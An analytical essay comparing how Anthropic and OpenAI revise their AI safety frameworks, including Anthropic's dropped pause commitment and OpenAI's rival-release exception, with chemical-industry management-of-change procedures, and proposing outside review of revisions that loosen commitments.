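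The law seems to have affected which risks the frameworks cover. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework because the risk did not meet its new criteria for severe harm. A year later, the governance framework listed "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as one of four risks. The most likely reason is the EU code, which names the same risk. But OpenAI still calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it, so the change may affect the framework's text more than OpenAI's practice.

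### Anthropic's version 3 and the five matters

The third version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is the clearest test of the comparison. The previous version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks "below acceptable levels". That commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not put those measures in place.

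Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections, including filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It moved the stronger measures it expects future models to need, such as security against theft by most governments, into the recommendations. It also dropped the implied promise to pause, except in a few situations that depend on what competitors are doing.

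The US chemical rule would have required Anthropic to address five matters before making such a change. It would not have required the company to publish anything, so Anthropic may have records that it has not made public.

Anthropic (2026) explained the technical basis for its change at length. It said that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which says that its highest security level is "currently not possible".

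The explanation is less complete on individual changes. Williams and Freund found no stated reason for removing radiological and nuclear risks or dropping references to cyber operations. Anthropic's changelog went through the main changes in version 2.0 one by one, but its entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to the announcement. Anthropic's page of past versions (2026) has marked-up copies for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 3.0. Because version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, a marked-up copy might have been unreadable, but a table of every commitment dropped, kept or added would have been easy to use.

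**Impact on safety** was the weakest part. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could be less safe. That is a serious argument for the change, but it doesn't assess how the change could lead to an accident, which a reviewer would also want to know. Suppose a future model crosses a threshold and Anthropic can't protect it well enough. Under the old policy, the company would have had to pause or publicly rely on an exception for when rivals were less careful. Under the new one, it can publish a report that acknowledges a high risk and still release the model.

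Anthropic published its first Risk Report, but this assesses its models, not the effect of changing the policy. Williams and Freund came closer to a hazard review from outside. They concluded that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They were less worried than some critics, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. That doubt reduces the loss but doesn't remove it, because a safeguard that works one time in ten still prevents a tenth of the accidents it is meant to prevent, provided that a pause by one company would prevent any.

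Anthropic handled operating procedures well. The new policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months and specifies who drafts it, who comments and who approves it. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors are already creating, the board and the trust, as well as the chief executive, must approve the report. Anthropic also updated its internal policy on reporting violations to match version 3.0. It gave staff the updated policy in February and published it on 24 March.

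**Time period.** The policy took effect on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic described it as a living document but set no date for checking whether the new approach had reduced risk more than the old one. HSE would want such a check within six months to a year of an organizational change at a plant.

The rule on who authorizes a revision is public, but neither the policy nor the announcement includes a record of the approval, so an outsider can't tell when the board voted, whether anyone dissented or what the trust advised. The record matters because the two people who propose changes are the chief executive and the officer who would otherwise be the natural internal critic.

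Anthropic would probably pass an inspection under the American MOC clause, which sets no limit on acceptable risk. California's refinery rule would be harder to satisfy. If the pause had been a recommendation under that rule, Anthropic could most plausibly have justified dropping it by arguing that it was infeasible or that the substitute was at least as protective. In its announcement, Anthropic makes a fair case that some later safeguards are infeasible for one company. It has a much weaker case that Risk Reports and published goals protect people as well as a pause would, and it doesn't claim that they do.

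Williams and Freund were still fairly positive. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise openly and add other measures. They preferred the third option because the second would have tempted the company to understate the extra risk. They also report Anthropic's concern that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since this would trigger burdensome measures. Plant staff with a slow MOC system have a similar reason to call a change a replacement in kind.

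The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is more critical and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund also worry that others will copy the weaker promises without the added reporting. Chemical plants have no close parallel to this risk, since one firm removing a relief valve does not usually persuade its competitors to remove theirs.

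### A rival's release as an emergency change

In the public summary of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line.

The full clause is stricter than the summary's opening words suggest. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It can then lower its safeguards in that area only if it:

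- judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

This clause is better than some chemical firms' emergency procedures because it requires OpenAI to assess the risk before acting. But it has no time limit, sets no date for a fuller review, and does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves or withdraws its model. A plant that bypassed an automatic shutdown on those terms could leave it bypassed for years.

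The condition about staying ahead of the rival offers little protection by itself. Suppose that 100 people a year try to use OpenAI's model to cause severe harm, and its safeguards stop 99 of them. A third of those 99 then try the rival's model, which stops only half. The number who succeed is:

1 + (99 × 1/3 × 1/2) = 17.5

Now suppose OpenAI relaxes its safeguards so that they stop only 60 people:

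40 + (60 × 1/3 × 1/2) = 50

OpenAI still stops a larger share than its rival, but the number who succeed has almost tripled. Lowering the safeguards would make no difference only if everyone OpenAI stopped went to the rival and the rival stopped nobody. The condition about overall risk should therefore rule out most adjustments, if the people applying it are honest and well informed about both models. But OpenAI's leadership would be applying it to their own product while a competitor was taking their customers.

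A rival's release probably should not count as an emergency, since keeping OpenAI's safeguards in place for another month would rarely be dangerous. It would mainly cost money, so the full procedure seems more suitable.

Anthropic's policy shows how an exception can grow. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor on course to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version allowed this whenever another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. In version 3.0 the exception became the normal arrangement. Anthropic now starts from the lower level of protection and promises more only if it has a clear lead or its competitors do the same. In its defence, Anthropic made the change before any such situation had arisen, so it had time to think,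 whereas the staff at Flixborough gave themselves a few days.

### What the chemical procedure offers

A major advantage of MOC for AI is that a company can adopt it immediately, without a new law or agency. This matters while the federal government remains wary of regulation. MOC would also require little extra work. Anthropic already writes down its reasons for revisions, so it would mainly have to add a safety assessment and an approval record, and finish both before a revision takes effect.

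The procedure also suits a field that changes quickly. Anthropic issued four more versions in the 134 days after version 3.0. Assessing them one after another, at the 90 days the British offshore regulator normally takes, would have taken 360 days. In practice, a regulator would have ignored the typo corrections and could have combined some of the rest. But test results can arrive faster than a company can revise its policy. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached its highest threshold for cyberattacks. The evaluations were a few days old, and OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. In 2025 it had said that it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. A developer that leaves such an update until the test results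 come in may have to write it in a hurry.

Some loosening is also good for safety. In its review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and that the extra time had produced better tests. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic disclosed the lapse and gave a plausible reason for the extension, that frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve their methods, although a sceptic could compare it to a plant manager who deals with an overdue action by moving the deadline. A rule that made every relaxation very difficult could have kept worse tests in use.

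Writing reasons down also lets other people find mistakes. Readers pointed out two unclear passages in version 3.0, and Anthropic revised them in version 3.1 on 2 April, 37 days after version 3.0 came out. If Anthropic had published a draft, the same readers could have found them before the policy took effect. A short comment period would probably be the easiest improvement for any developer to make.

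### What an AI developer lacks

The screening step is hard to apply to AI developers. A plant compares a new valve with the design specification, but a developer's framework is itself the closest thing it has to a specification. Revising the framework is more like changing a safe operating limit than replacing a part.

In version 3.0, a model crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic has since explained that this refers to the overall pace of progress, not to researchers' productivity. If progress would otherwise have slowed to half its old rate, and AI tools double it to restore the old rate, the model has not crossed the threshold under version 3.4. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect a runaway acceleration, which seems sensible. But crossing it is also one of the conditions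 that make outside review of a Risk Report compulsory, so the definition can affect whether that review is required. A chemical plant would have to review a comparable change, such as raising an alarm's setpoint, even if the new setpoint were better.

Engineering standards are scarce too. Nypro could have checked its bypass against the bellows maker's guide, but AI developers have no comparable guide for estimating how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon. OpenAI's governance framework draws on general risk-management standards such as ISO 42001, but these cover how a firm organizes its work, not how much protection a given model needs. Anthropic says the science of evaluating models is not yet good enough to give definitive answers. A reviewer can therefore require the firm to address a change's impact on safety, but has no accepted way to check whether a persuasive answer is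 sound.

Management of organizational change is probably a better model for AI developers than MOC for equipment, because a new framework, like a reorganization, has no design specification to meet and usually comes from the top of the firm. HSE's methods, such as task mapping and testing a change against an imagined emergency, would transfer fairly well, though independent reviewers of a chief executive's proposal would have to come from outside the firm.

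Chemical plants also have outside institutions that back up self-approval. AI developers have only some of them.

| Backing for MOC at a US plant | Nearest counterpart for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| OSHA inspectors can visit and read the records | The European Commission can evaluate models; the US government's early access is officially voluntary |
| OSHA can issue fines and orders to correct a violation | California and the EU can impose penalties, but no law sets the level of protection in a voluntary framework |
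| The CSB investigates accidents and publishes what it finds | No established counterpart |
| Employers must consult workers on the MOC procedure, and California refinery workers can join the reviews | Anthropic's staff can report violations anonymously, and at least 200 can read unredacted Risk Reports, but neither gives them a part in revising the policy |

The lack of an accident investigator may matter most in the long run. Chemical firms learned much of what they know about change review from detailed public reports on accidents like those at Williams Geismar and Texas City. AI developers are writing rules for disasters that have not happened yet, so they can't check those rules against such reports.

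Those disasters could also be much larger. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Neither Flixborough nor Texas City killed that many people. Piper Alpha did, and it led Britain to require offshore operators to have their safety cases accepted by a regulator.

### Outside evaluators and a shelved model

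In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give outsiders more access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

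These evaluators are more like the independent verifiers on British offshore platforms than like regulators. They can find a fault and tell the public, which a plant's own reviewers usually can't. But they are there by agreement with the company, and neither agreement lets them block a revision. AI developers could promise to refer every material revision to the evaluators for comment, as British duty holders must with their verifiers, and to publish the comments alongside the new policy. Evaluators who already work inside the company could probably comment within days.

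Anthropic's trust has gained some power as well. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The board still only has to consult the trust on changes to the policy itself. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check of whether it followed its main procedures, but the check doesn't assess whether the policy is good.

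There is some evidence that a company's own standards can stop the release of a valuable product. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to a Reuters account of a Wall Street Journal report. The decision resembles a pre-startup safety review that keeps a plant shut, as the one at Bayer CropScience should have done. But OpenAI was applying an existing standard, so the case is weaker evidence about what a firm would do if it could release a model by changing the standard, particularly if a rival were ahead.

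### Deciding which revisions need an outsider

Some writers have used safety cases as a model instead of MOC. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes how a developer could argue that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, for instance because they lack the ability or because strong controls contain them. Anthropic said that safety cases had inspired parts of its 2024 policy. Its 2026 recommendations go further, calling for developers to make a strong argument for safety and for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. This is close to the British offshore system, but Anthropic recommends it for the industry and has not bound itself to it.

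A regulator or other outside body would need to approve a revision in advance only if it allows something the old version of the framework ruled out. The firm could approve any other revision alone, much as a plant approves a replacement in kind, with the old version serving as the specification. The table applies this test to Anthropic's revisions since March 2025. The verdicts are inferences from the company's own texts and summaries.

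| Version | Main changes | Does it allow something new? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Yes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from a security standard | Yes |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the implied pause; adds Risk Reports | Yes |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies the research threshold and the use of internal feedback | Arguably |
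| 3.2, April 2026 | Gives the trust more power over outside review | No |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Depends on whether the new threshold is higher |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Lets fewer staff see unredacted Risk Reports; requires disclosure of redactions | Yes |

Anthropic's own labels are a poor guide to how significant a change is. The company called version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy a minor revision, but it narrowed a security standard in the same month the standard first took effect. Anthropic reasoned that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by insiders, and an outside reviewer might well have agreed.

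Small changes in wording can also matter. Version 3.0 called for "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each Risk Report. By version 3.4, the policy only requires Anthropic to seek comprehensive internal feedback, which could come from people who helped write the report. The only related changelog entry, for version 3.1, describes a change in how the company uses internal feedback and calls that update mostly a clarification. A reader would have to compare the two texts to notice that the word "separate" is gone.

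Outside acceptance of changes would be much more practical for AI developers than for chemical companies. At least four of the seven revisions Anthropic made to its framework in about 15 months allowed something new. If all 12 companies with frameworks made such revisions at that rate, outside reviewers would have roughly 38 cases a year. OSHA's standard covers almost 9,000 employers, many of which make hundreds of changes a year, so it is hard to avoid letting them approve their own changes.

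The test has drawbacks. It would delay relaxations that improve safety, such as allowing more time between evaluations to make them better. The reviewers would therefore need a quick way to approve simple cases. A company might also promise less at the outset, because it would need permission to remove a commitment but not to add one. The law could limit this by setting minimum commitments for every framework. Someone would also have to employ reviewers who understand the models well enough to disagree with the people who built them, and many such specialists now work for the developers.
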